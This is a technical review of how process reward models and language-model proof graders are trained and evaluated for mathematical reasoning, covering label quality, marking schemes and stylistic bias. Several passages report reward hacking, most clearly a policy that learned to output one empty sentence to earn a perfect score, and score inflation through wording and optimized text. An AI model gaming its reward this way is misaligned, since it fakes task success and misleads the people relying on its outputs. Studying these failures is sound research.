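The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels wrongly flagged a mistake in 59% of the sound olympiad solutions but only 9% of the sound GSM8K solutions. This gap is expected from the calculation above, since valid steps on harder problems lead to success less often. The Math-Shepherd PRM made the opposite error and accepted nearly everything. The two PRMs' training datasets differ in their problems, their solutions and the models used to continue those solutions, so the labelling method alone doesn't determine which error is more common.

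The comparison between Monte Carlo and the model judge is the best controlled, because only the labels changed. The human labels cover different solutions, which Lightman and colleagues chose because they were hard to grade, so part of the human labels' advantage may come from that choice.

Monte Carlo labels are especially weak when a solution reaches the right answer despite an invalid step, which is the kind of case that motivated step labels. A model continuing from the invalid step will often reach the right answer too, so the step gets a positive label. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, found the mistake 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

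This weakness is easy to miss because researchers long judged PRMs by having them pick the best of several solutions and checking only whether the chosen solution's final answer was right. On that test, a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning. With eight solutions to choose from, the ranking almost reversed. The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. A majority vote among the eight answers scored higher than both, at 66.2%.

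### Labels from a model judge

A language model can also read a solution and label each step directly. This avoids confusing validity with success, but the labels' accuracy depends on how well the model does mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a judge on ProcessBench and wrongly rejected 42% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5 but wrongly rejected 45% of them. The best judge, o1-mini, scored 87.9 and wrongly rejected only 4%. These models all date from 2024, and far stronger ones are now available. Labels from a model judge therefore probably rank below human labels in the table above more because Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B than because of the method.

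Stronger judges can still disagree when the labelling criterion is unclear. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a reasoning model to label steps in tasks where a policy searches for documents before answering. The researchers checked 50 of its solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. When they compared labels with those of leading models, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The judges had to decide whether a reasoning step added useful new information, which is much more a matter of opinion than whether the step is correct.

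### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among the approaches that did not work for DeepSeek, and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources. DeepSeek found that PRMs could rank finished solutions well, but that this benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

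The evidence on labels supports the second reason, at least for the methods available at the time, and there is some support for the first. Models divide their solutions into paragraphs so inconsistently that Zheng and colleagues had a language model redivide every solution before annotation. They then had to remove the solutions in which this had changed the final answer.

### Keeping only labels that agree

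Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions using both Monte Carlo estimation and a model judge. They kept only the roughly 40% for which both methods placed the first mistake at the same step or both found no mistakes. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Simple arithmetic suggests why keeping only the labels on which the judge and Monte Carlo estimation agree didn't beat using the judge alone. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps and wrongly accepts 30% of invalid ones, independently of the Monte Carlo result. For the valid step in the earlier example, the two agree 56% of the time, and only 8% of the agreed labels are wrong. For the invalid step that later steps often repair, they agree 37% of the time, and 68% of the agreed labels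 are wrong. The agreed labels are more accurate than the judge's own only where Monte Carlo estimation is right more than half the time.

Filtering may also remove many of the most useful examples. A sound judge and a Monte Carlo estimate tend to disagree on valid steps that rarely lead to success, and these steps are concentrated in hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept half, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It accepted 86% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 41% for the earlier Monte Carlo PRM. This improvement comes from more data as well as cleaner labels.

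### Correcting labels during training

Xie and colleagues try to repair wrong labels instead of discarding them. To reduce false positives, they first have a small language model read every continuation that reached the right answer and check whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter model doing this check, agreement with human labels rose, but only to between 67% and 69%.

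They then train a PRM on these labels, replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold with that score, and train again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds. The idea is that a model trained on many examples learns the general pattern before it learns the individual errors, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. This should work for errors scattered at random. But if Monte Carlo estimation regularly marks a certain kind of valid step wrong, the PRM will learn to do the same, and its scores will give no basis for correcting those labels.

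The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second, though the success rates printed beside the 44.3 imply about 47. One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A step in the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

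On hard problems, almost all of the PRM's improvement after both stages came from finding more mistakes in flawed solutions, which doesn't support Xie and colleagues' description of the second stage as mainly a remedy for false negatives. The share of sound solutions the PRM accepted went from 60.1% before either stage to 60.5% after both on OlympiadBench, and from 54.6% to 61.9% on Omni-MATH. The final PRM still rejected about four in ten sound solutions on both sets.

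### Learning without step labels

Another option is to train a PRM to identify wrong steps using only final answers, without step labels. Uesato and colleagues had found early signs that this was possible. On GSM8K, they trained reward models only on whether the final answer was right, and the models' predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the answer labels used in training.

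Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, build on the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their PRM estimates, for each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution has gone wrong by that point. It combines these into one estimate for the whole solution and compares that with the correctness of the final answer. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

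$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a setting unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Wen and colleagues' proof. A small value puts nearly all the weight on the step most likely to be wrong, and a large value spreads the weight evenly. For three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.87 with $\alpha$ = 0.2 and 0.52 with $\alpha$ = 1. Taking the highest probability failed in early tests because the PRM learned to judge only the last step.

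A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on the labels. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the benchmark's own MATH problems, which slightly favours their method. They also acknowledge that the principle fails when a solution reaches the right answer by an invalid step. Training then leads the PRM to rate every step of that solution as valid. If an answer checker rejects a sound solution, the PRM learns to rate one of its valid steps as wrong.

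Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or reference answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a possible first mistake and a minus sign after the mistake, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. They score several solutions together so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM is trained to choose the positions with the highest joint score. Without a correction, this score could be misleadingly high when every solution had its mistake at the same step.

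On the four parts of ProcessBench, this PRM scored between 8 and 13 points higher than the same language model judging each solution separately. But the method can only draw out judgments the model already tends to make. If the model tends to reject unfamiliar but valid arguments, the training would not correct this.

The table shows average ProcessBench scores for these methods. Their starting points differ, so the scores can't be used to rank them. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, which is a rough reference point.

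| Method | Before | After | What "before" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two sources, Zhang and colleagues | 40.1 | 73.5 | Monte Carlo labels, fewer solutions |
| Correction during training, Xie and colleagues | 30.4 | 57.4 | Monte Carlo labels, same solutions |
| Final answers only, Jia and colleagues | 27.8 | 40.2 | Monte Carlo labels, same solutions |
| No labels, Gadetsky and colleagues | 37.2 | 48.4 | The same model as a judge |

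Step labels still seem to matter for finding mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a process reward model trained on automatically generated labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without locating mistakes precisely. When they used PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, their own PRM averaged 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for a version trained on human labels and 60.6% for Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which is much better at finding errors. Their PRM was also less prone to reward hacking than the human-label version. But the selection test was scored only on final answers, so it can't show whether the chosen solutions contained invalid steps.

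## Are correct solutions marked down for detours and unexpected methods?

A correct solution can look different from the one the developers stored. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. The stored proof factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6.

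A correct rollout might use a different method, such as induction. Going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even. Another rollout might use the reference method but prove divisibility by 3 first, or leave out a step that seems obvious. A third might start with a false claim, notice the mistake and repair it. The verifier has no final answer to compare, so it has to read the argument, and it can wrongly penalize any of these departures, though the evidence is strongest for repaired mistakes.

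### Wrong starts that the solver repairs

One rollout for this problem might run:

1. n³ − n = n(n² − 1).
2. n² − 1 is always even.
3. So n³ − n is even.
4. Wait, for n = 2, n² − 1 is 3. But n² − 1 is odd only when n is even, so the product is even anyway.
5. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), so the product consists of three consecutive numbers, one of which is a multiple of 3.
6. So n³ − n is divisible by 6.

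Line 2 is false, but the proof is complete by line 6. Under the usual rule for step labels, annotators look only for the first mistake, so they would stop at line 2. Developers then either leave lines 3 to 6 out of the training data, so the PRM is never trained on a good step that follows a bad one, or label them all as incorrect, so it learns to treat the recovery as a further mistake.

Jia and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that later steps inherit an earlier error, so whether each step is correct on its own is ill-defined. They therefore label the whole solution up to each step, and once it contains an error, they count it as wrong however it continues. This reasoning fits line 3, which depends on line 2, but not line 4, which rejects line 2 and argues independently of it.

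Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that the rule suited models that wrote short solutions and rarely corrected themselves. Reasoning models often correct themselves. To see whether this matters, they tested three published PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Solutions in one set had no mistakes, and those in the other had mistakes that the solver had repaired. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

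| PRM | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The Qwen model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their filtered labels, lost 10 percentage points, and the Math-Shepherd model lost 52. Some of the gap may come from difficulty, since models probably make and repair more mistakes on hard problems, where PRMs reject more sound solutions anyway. A PRM is also correct to flag line 2, and rejecting the whole solution is a false negative only if the PRM is meant to judge the argument the solver ends up with.

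### Labelling steps after a mistake

Yang and colleagues replace the first-error rule with two rules for the steps that follow a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a new approach that is free of errors. The table applies each rule to the rollout above. Its last column shows another option, removing whatever the solver has retracted and grading the rest.

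| Line | Stop at first error | All later steps wrong | Yang and colleagues | Retracted steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | removed |
| 3 | no label | wrong | wrong | removed |
| 4 to 6 | no label | wrong | correct | correct |

The team prompted a reasoning model to label steps using the two rules, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. They then used PRMs to choose among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Their PRM chose a solution with the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024, it tied with the Math-Shepherd model at 26.7%.

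On individual steps, the new PRM had a precision of 85% and a recall of 81%, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.83. The next best PRM scored 0.77. Marking every step correct would have scored about 0.76 if about 60% of the steps were correct. The results of one competing PRM suggest that share, since it accepted 99% of the correct steps with a precision of 61%. So the older PRMs did little or no better than accepting every step, while the new one beat that baseline by about 0.07.

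The first-error rule can't be the only reason some PRMs reject repaired solutions. The published Math-Shepherd model accepted only 38% of the correct steps in this test. When Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on the Math-Shepherd dataset, it accepted 99%. The data came from the same source, so the starting model or the details of training must account for much of the difference.

The team also trained PRMs on their own labels and on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions, which contain about a million steps. When choosing among 64 solutions, the PRM trained on the team's labels picked a correct one 78.6% of the time, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels 76.0%. The labels differed in method as well as rule, so this gap doesn't isolate the rule's effect. To measure that, the same model would have to label the same solutions under both rules.

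### Grading the argument that still stands

Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis but say that a simple conceptual transformation extends their method to backtracking. One such transformation could be to remove retracted steps. Their principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step would still apply, but only to lines 1, 4, 5 and 6.

Human graders already work roughly this way. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's grades for competition proofs with those of experts. The experts graded the final argument, while the model combined all the attempts and penalized early mistakes heavily. In one case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations for a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, then restarted and produced a valid proof.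 The grading model gave correct solutions of this kind scores close to zero.

To remove retracted steps, the grader must decide what the solver has retracted. A solver may write "wait", change a single line and still rely on a conclusion drawn from the old one. Ma and colleagues generate marking schemes with a prompt under which the grader scores only the best proof if a solution contains several distinct ones. The prompt also includes a suggested deduction, such as a maximum of 5 points out of 7, if the proofs contain contradictory claims. A grader could mistakenly apply this deduction to a repaired solution, which nearly always contains contradictory claims because the repair contradicts the mistake.

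He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, penalize a wrong start but not the recovery from it. When a solution has a correct final answer, they prompt a model to find the step where the solver noticed an error, trace the error to the earliest step responsible, and judge the steps in between. This takes less mathematical ability than checking the proof from scratch, because the solver has often explained what went wrong. The reflective steps always count as correct, so that training does not discourage reflection.

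They then merge neighbouring steps with the same verdict and give each merged passage one reward, positive or negative, of size

$$r = \alpha \times \text{share of the group's rollouts that are correct}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If one rollout in eight is correct, a wrong start costs only α/8. If all eight are correct, it costs the full α. Exploration is therefore cheap on hard problems, and the pressure to be direct grows as the policy improves. Merging also prevents the policy from earning more by repeating good steps.

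Trained on 1,800 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 6 points on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points, or two of the competition's 30 problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that the step judgments are considerably unstable. The method also changes several things at once, so these gains don't show how much the treatment of wrong starts contributed.

### Does a marking scheme tie the grader to one method?

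For the divisibility problem, a marking scheme based on the reference proof might give 2 points for the factorization, 2 for showing that one factor is even, and 3 for showing that one factor is a multiple of 3. A grader that applied this scheme literally would give the induction proof almost no points.

Partial credit of this kind can do as much harm in training as an outright rejection. Suppose a group consists of four correct proofs, and the grader gives 7 points to three of them and 4 points to the fourth, which uses an unexpected method. Under GRPO, the first three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The update makes the fourth proof less likely, even though it is correct and received more than half marks.

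Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what marking schemes do. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs by three reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The experts treated the scheme as a guide and gave credit for valid alternatives. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within one point 87.5% of the time.

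The team then varied the material given to the grading model. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, in points out of 7. A positive bias means the model gave more points than the experts on average.

| Material supplied | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution added | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme added | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both added | 0.96 | −0.01 |

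The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both the marking scheme and the reference solution, runs it five times and takes the median score, which lowers the average error to 0.93. With the marking scheme alone, o3 graded too harshly, and adding the reference solution removed that bias. So a reference solution does not necessarily make a grader less tolerant. On good proofs (scoring 5 to 7), o3 gave 0.8 points more with both documents than with neither.

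These averages could still hide a penalty for unusual methods, since most good proofs probably use well-known ones. The experts also used the same marking schemes as the model, so if a scheme undervalued some method, both could make the same error and the comparison would miss it. With newly generated schemes, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, so part of the benefit of the original schemes comes from sharing the experts' conventions.

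The experts who reviewed the generated schemes reported that partial credit usually followed the official solution and overlooked other approaches that lead to weaker but useful results. For one American olympiad problem, the official scheme based points on the strength of the bound a student proved, whatever the method, while the generated scheme gave points for completing steps of the official solution.

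ProofGrader's mistakes don't clearly show a penalty for unexpected methods. Its scores were at least two points too low about as often as they were at least two points too high (12.2% against 10.8%), according to the paper's main text, though the appendix gives the threshold as more than one point. Ma and colleagues examined 50 disagreements by hand and found that, apart from early missteps, the grader gave too little credit because it counted one flaw twice or required trivial justifications. In one example, a proof that used coordinates mislabelled a point, and the grader treated everything that depended on that point as unproven. The method was valid and perhaps unexpected, but the proof lost marks because of the mislabelling.

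Unusual methods also received too much credit. One model tried to prove a result with a "height function" but never checked that the paths it constructed did not cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader rewarded the sophisticated framework anyway. An unfamiliar method makes a proof harder to judge, so a grader may give it too little credit or too much.

### Instructions about alternative methods

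Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, try to find a reference that matches the solution's own method. They argue that a model can't fairly judge progress along a route it can't complete itself, even if it can solve the problem another way. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their system groups similar solutions, picks the group closest to the proof it is grading, and builds a marking scheme from that group. For the induction proof above, it would look for another induction proof.

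They report closer agreement with human grades than a single prompt without references gave. That prompt was a weak baseline. On proofs from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades of models' competition solutions, its grades were off by an average of 2.3 points out of 7, whereas giving every proof the average grade would have been off by 1.9. Most of its errors were grades that were too high, especially for weak proofs.

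The approach depends on someone having already published a solution by a similar method. For a proof that uses a new method, the closest group may be a poor match. The grader also takes a contradiction with the reference to mean that the solution is wrong at that step. This is sound if the contradiction is real, but a grader can mistake a different definition or construction for a contradiction.

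In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using scores from a language model as the reward. Each problem has one marking scheme, but a scheme can list several routes. One geometry scheme has a main route that uses a known theorem about pairs of points in a triangle and an alternative that calculates angles directly. The grader counts only the one of these two routes that earns more points.

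A proof by coordinates would fit neither route well, which matters because the human evaluator who read the trained model's proofs noted its strong preference for computation-heavy arguments in geometry. Another marking scheme, for a problem about pairs of grid paths that never meet, gives six of its seven points to steps of a standard counting argument. On a literal reading, a rollout that counted the pairs correctly with a recurrence could earn only the point for the final answer.

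Qu and colleagues tested five grading prompts on 438 MathArena proofs by comparing the resulting scores with human grades. They first subtracted each problem's average score from its individual scores, because a grader that is equally harsh on every attempt at a problem does no harm under GRPO. The last column of the table shows the average difference from the human grades after this adjustment.

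| Prompt | Treatment of other valid methods | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OPC | Grader must follow the scheme's steps exactly | 1.57 |
| Simple | Not mentioned | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | Credit equivalent steps, with no penalty for another order or lemma | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Not mentioned | 1.36 |
| ProofBench Strict | Credit equivalent steps, but penalize omitted ones | 1.21 |

The team chose the strict prompt, which they describe as rejecting solutions that deviate from the scheme, but its wording is less consistent than that. The grader must give credit for "equivalent" steps in a different valid method, yet must also automatically penalize any omitted step from the scheme. Both instructions apply to the induction proof, since it never factorizes anything, and the prompt leaves the choice between them to the model.

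Strictness about the method does not explain the ranking, because OPC is at least as strict and did worst. The data may also favour harsh prompts. Mahdavi and colleagues note that a large share of MathArena's grades are zero. A prompt that withholds points from bad proofs will do well on such data even if it wrongly marks down a few correct but unusual proofs.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of prompts points to the same trade-off. The table compares a flexible prompt with one that penalizes any deviation from the scheme. Rank agreement (Kendall's tau, maximum 1) measures how well the model orders proofs of the same problem.

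| Grading model | Error, flexible / strict | Bias, flexible / strict | Rank agreement, flexible / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 / 1.10 | −0.01 / −0.30 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 / 1.27 | +0.76 / +0.40 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 / 1.23 | +0.63 / +0.32 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, the strict prompt lowered every model's scores by about a third of a point. This helped the two models that were too generous and hurt the one that wasn't, and the ordering of proofs became slightly worse for all three. They conclude that weaker graders need stricter instructions, but GRPO depends on score differences within a group, so on this evidence the flexible prompt would be better for training. The QED-Nano results favour the strict prompt even after overall shifts in scores are removed, though they come from a different grading model and mostly different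 proofs. Developers would need to repeat the comparison with their own grader.

In QED-Nano's second test, adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made the graders agree slightly less with scores from Gemini 3 Pro, which used a prompt adapted from ProofBench. For the grader used in training, the error rose from 1.19 to 1.26. The test did not compare the graders' scores with experts' scores.

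### The same method with fewer or different steps

A grader can also reject a correct solution that takes the expected route but leaves something out. Qu and colleagues saw this when running their trained model inside a procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a model repeatedly grades and rewrites its own solutions. The procedure's prompts require rigorous proofs, but good solutions to olympiad problems that need only a final answer often skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions. The procedure therefore rejected such solutions and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes less accurate.

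As a result, the model's score on these problems fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The same procedure raised the score of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 61.5% to 69.8%, so demanding rigour does not always lower scores. Demanding rigour suits proof competitions better than tasks graded only on the final answer.

Marking schemes also deduct points for trivial slips. Ma and colleagues' prompt rules out deductions for notation or wording unless the slip makes the argument invalid, but their experts found that several schemes still took off points for minor calculation errors. One of the QED-Nano schemes, based on the same framework, takes off a point for notation errors or mislabelling even if they don't affect the logic.

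The GIMO prompt limits how much a small gap counts against a solution. When a step lacks justification but its conclusion may be right, the grader notes the gap, assumes the conclusion and checks the rest of the proof. A solution can therefore still get credit for later steps even if the grader wrongly marks an earlier one as a gap. If a step makes a false claim, however, the grader stops following that line of argument.

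### Checking the verifier's objections

When a grader marks down a correct proof, a second model can check whether its objections are valid. In DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao and colleagues, a verifier lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A second model, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the list, and rates whether the flaws are real and justify the score.

If the verifier marked the induction proof down for not factorizing n³ − n, the meta-verifier would only have to judge whether that is a flaw, which is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes. During training, the verifier's reward for an accurate score is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. If the score is correctly low but the critique cites invented flaws and is rated 0.2, the verifier gets only a fifth of the full reward.

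Shao and colleagues also use the check to label new proofs without human graders. The verifier examines each proof several times. Whenever it reports a problem, the meta-verifier reviews that report several times, and the objection counts only if most of the reviews confirm it. A proof gets a low label only if enough confirmed reports support that label, and a full score if no report is confirmed. This should remove false negatives caused by idiosyncratic objections, but not those caused by errors both models make, such as penalizing a proof for omitting trivial steps.

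Shao and colleagues report that training with a meta-verifier improved the verifier's critiques, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings of the critiques. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

### Agreement between experts as a yardstick

Experts also disagree about partial credit, so no one should expect a model to match a single expert exactly. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two experts' grades on 48 proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad before testing 20 models. The experts gave identical scores to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76.

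With standard prompts, every model the team tested on these proofs scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those documents, the best model scored 0.53. The documents helped on average but made some smaller models worse, because those models could not follow the reference solution and invented claims about it. The detailed comparison used models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the strongest available.

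The team also tried a more elaborate method, in which a model writes arguments for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judges how fair they are, making more attempts on the promising grades. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, from 0.46 with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement stayed at 0.66.

These results don't show whether graders penalize unexpected methods. Ospanov and colleagues made the 48 proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions, so nearly all of them follow the reference method. A grader could match the experts on this test and still fail to recognize a valid proof that uses a different method, such as induction. ProofBench contains alternative methods, but its proofs also differ in correctness, completeness and style, so a low score can't be attributed to the method alone. The evidence that these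 graders penalize unexpected methods therefore comes from individual examples and the wording of marking schemes.

A direct test would hold correctness fixed and change only the method. The forum solutions that Mahdavi and colleagues sorted by method would suit this test. Experts could first confirm that each solution deserves 7 points. A model could then grade each solution twice, once with a marking scheme based on the solution's method and once with a scheme based on a different method. Any points a solution lost only under the second scheme would measure the penalty for an unexpected method.

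## Do learned verifiers reward the way a solution is written?

A verifier has a stylistic bias if its verdict changes when a solution's wording changes but the mathematics does not. A solution should get the same score whether it introduces 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 with "find the sum of these three terms" or "add these numbers together". To show the bias, researchers have to reword a single solution, confirm that every calculation and inference is unchanged, and score both versions. Comparing solutions by different authors gives weaker evidence because they usually also differ in method or completeness.

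### Rewording ordinary solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four of which leave the mathematics intact. A language model checked every edit, and the researchers read the pairs of original and edited solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

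| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The four harmless edits changed the average scores by at most 0.04, so neither PRM shows much stylistic bias on ordinary solutions. The last row is more worrying, because removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by only 0.07 points, even though nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question.

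The results for flawed solutions are less reliable, because the paper's text and summary table conflict on mismatched questions. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes them, typically lowering the score by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses them. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop. The inserted assumptions are also a doubtful test. In the printed example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and the rest of the solution continues as before, so the argument is not necessarily invalid.

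### Training a policy on the scores

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got past 3% to 4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the team had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025 and reworded its solutions. The mean score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Solutions from the untrained policy averaged 0.246, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

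$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The policy still got almost every training problem wrong, and the researchers describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed. The 43% is approximate because the comparison has no reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording alone lowers any solution's score by 0.03, for example, the share due to learned style drops to 35%.

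Rewording mattered little in the first experiment and much more in the second, perhaps partly because the PRMs differed. The team tested the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model on ordinary solutions and trained against the smaller one. But a single PRM could also produce both results. Suppose a phrase adds 0.17 to a score and appears in one of every 20 ordinary solutions. Rewording all 20 lowers their average score by less than 0.01. A policy trained on the scores will learn to use the phrase every time, and rewording then lowers the average by the full 0.17.

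GRPO makes it easy for a policy to find such phrases because it scales even tiny score differences up to full-sized advantages. If four rollouts are equally correct and the PRM scores one 0.03 higher for its wording, the update discourages the other three. The harmless edits in the table above changed scores by about that much. A larger bias can also make the PRM score a polished wrong solution above a plainly written correct one.

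This was a very small test, with a weak policy and 30 training problems that it could hardly ever solve. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the PRM can only rank wrong solutions, so style has unusual influence. If the policy solved half its problems, the PRM would have differences in correctness to reward, and the share due to style might be much smaller.

In a separate test, text optimized directly to raise the PRMs' scores greatly inflated the smallest model's scores for flawed solutions but had little or no such effect on the two larger models.

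### Why an empty solution scored well

Training against the Qwen PRM failed differently. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

That sentence got a perfect score because it contains no mistake. The Qwen PRM detects the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues used a solution's lowest step score as its reward. Adding a step can lower that minimum but never raise it. A weak policy that attempts an AIME problem in ten steps will almost certainly get at least one wrong, so it is most likely to score well by writing a single step with no mathematics in it. With the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the reward was the last step's score. An empty opening doesn't improve that chance, so the policy had to write something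 that resembled progress.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies trained on mathematics often padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, or reduced them to very few steps, without getting more answers right.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest also checking the final answer, which would have stopped the empty sentence immediately, and combining PRMs that have different weaknesses. A policy that needed a high score from both PRMs would probably have gained little from the empty sentence, though this requirement would also add false negatives.

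### Expert solutions and model solutions

Learned verifiers may also favour solutions that look like model-written ones. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, collected 70 research-level problems from mathematics faculty, who also wrote a solution to each. The team added nine language-model solutions per problem, four correct and five wrong, and checked every one by hand. Four language models then scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, 64 times each. The table shows how often the expert's solution, and the correct solutions on average, scored higher than the average wrong solution to the same problem.

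| Judge | Expert's solution | Correct solutions on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 83% |

Three of the four judges did about as well as chance on the experts' solutions. A generative reward model based on Qwen3-235B did worse, preferring the expert's solution in 27% of cases.

Son and colleagues attribute this to style, arguing that experts tend to write tersely and rely on intuition, while judges give too much weight to length and conventional formatting. But some of the expert solutions also leave out mathematics. One reduces its problem to computing a particular algebraic object and stops there, calling the rest standard. The grading prompt instructs judges to look for gaps and to treat high-level arguments as insufficient unless they are justified, so a judge that gives this solution a low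 score is following its instructions.

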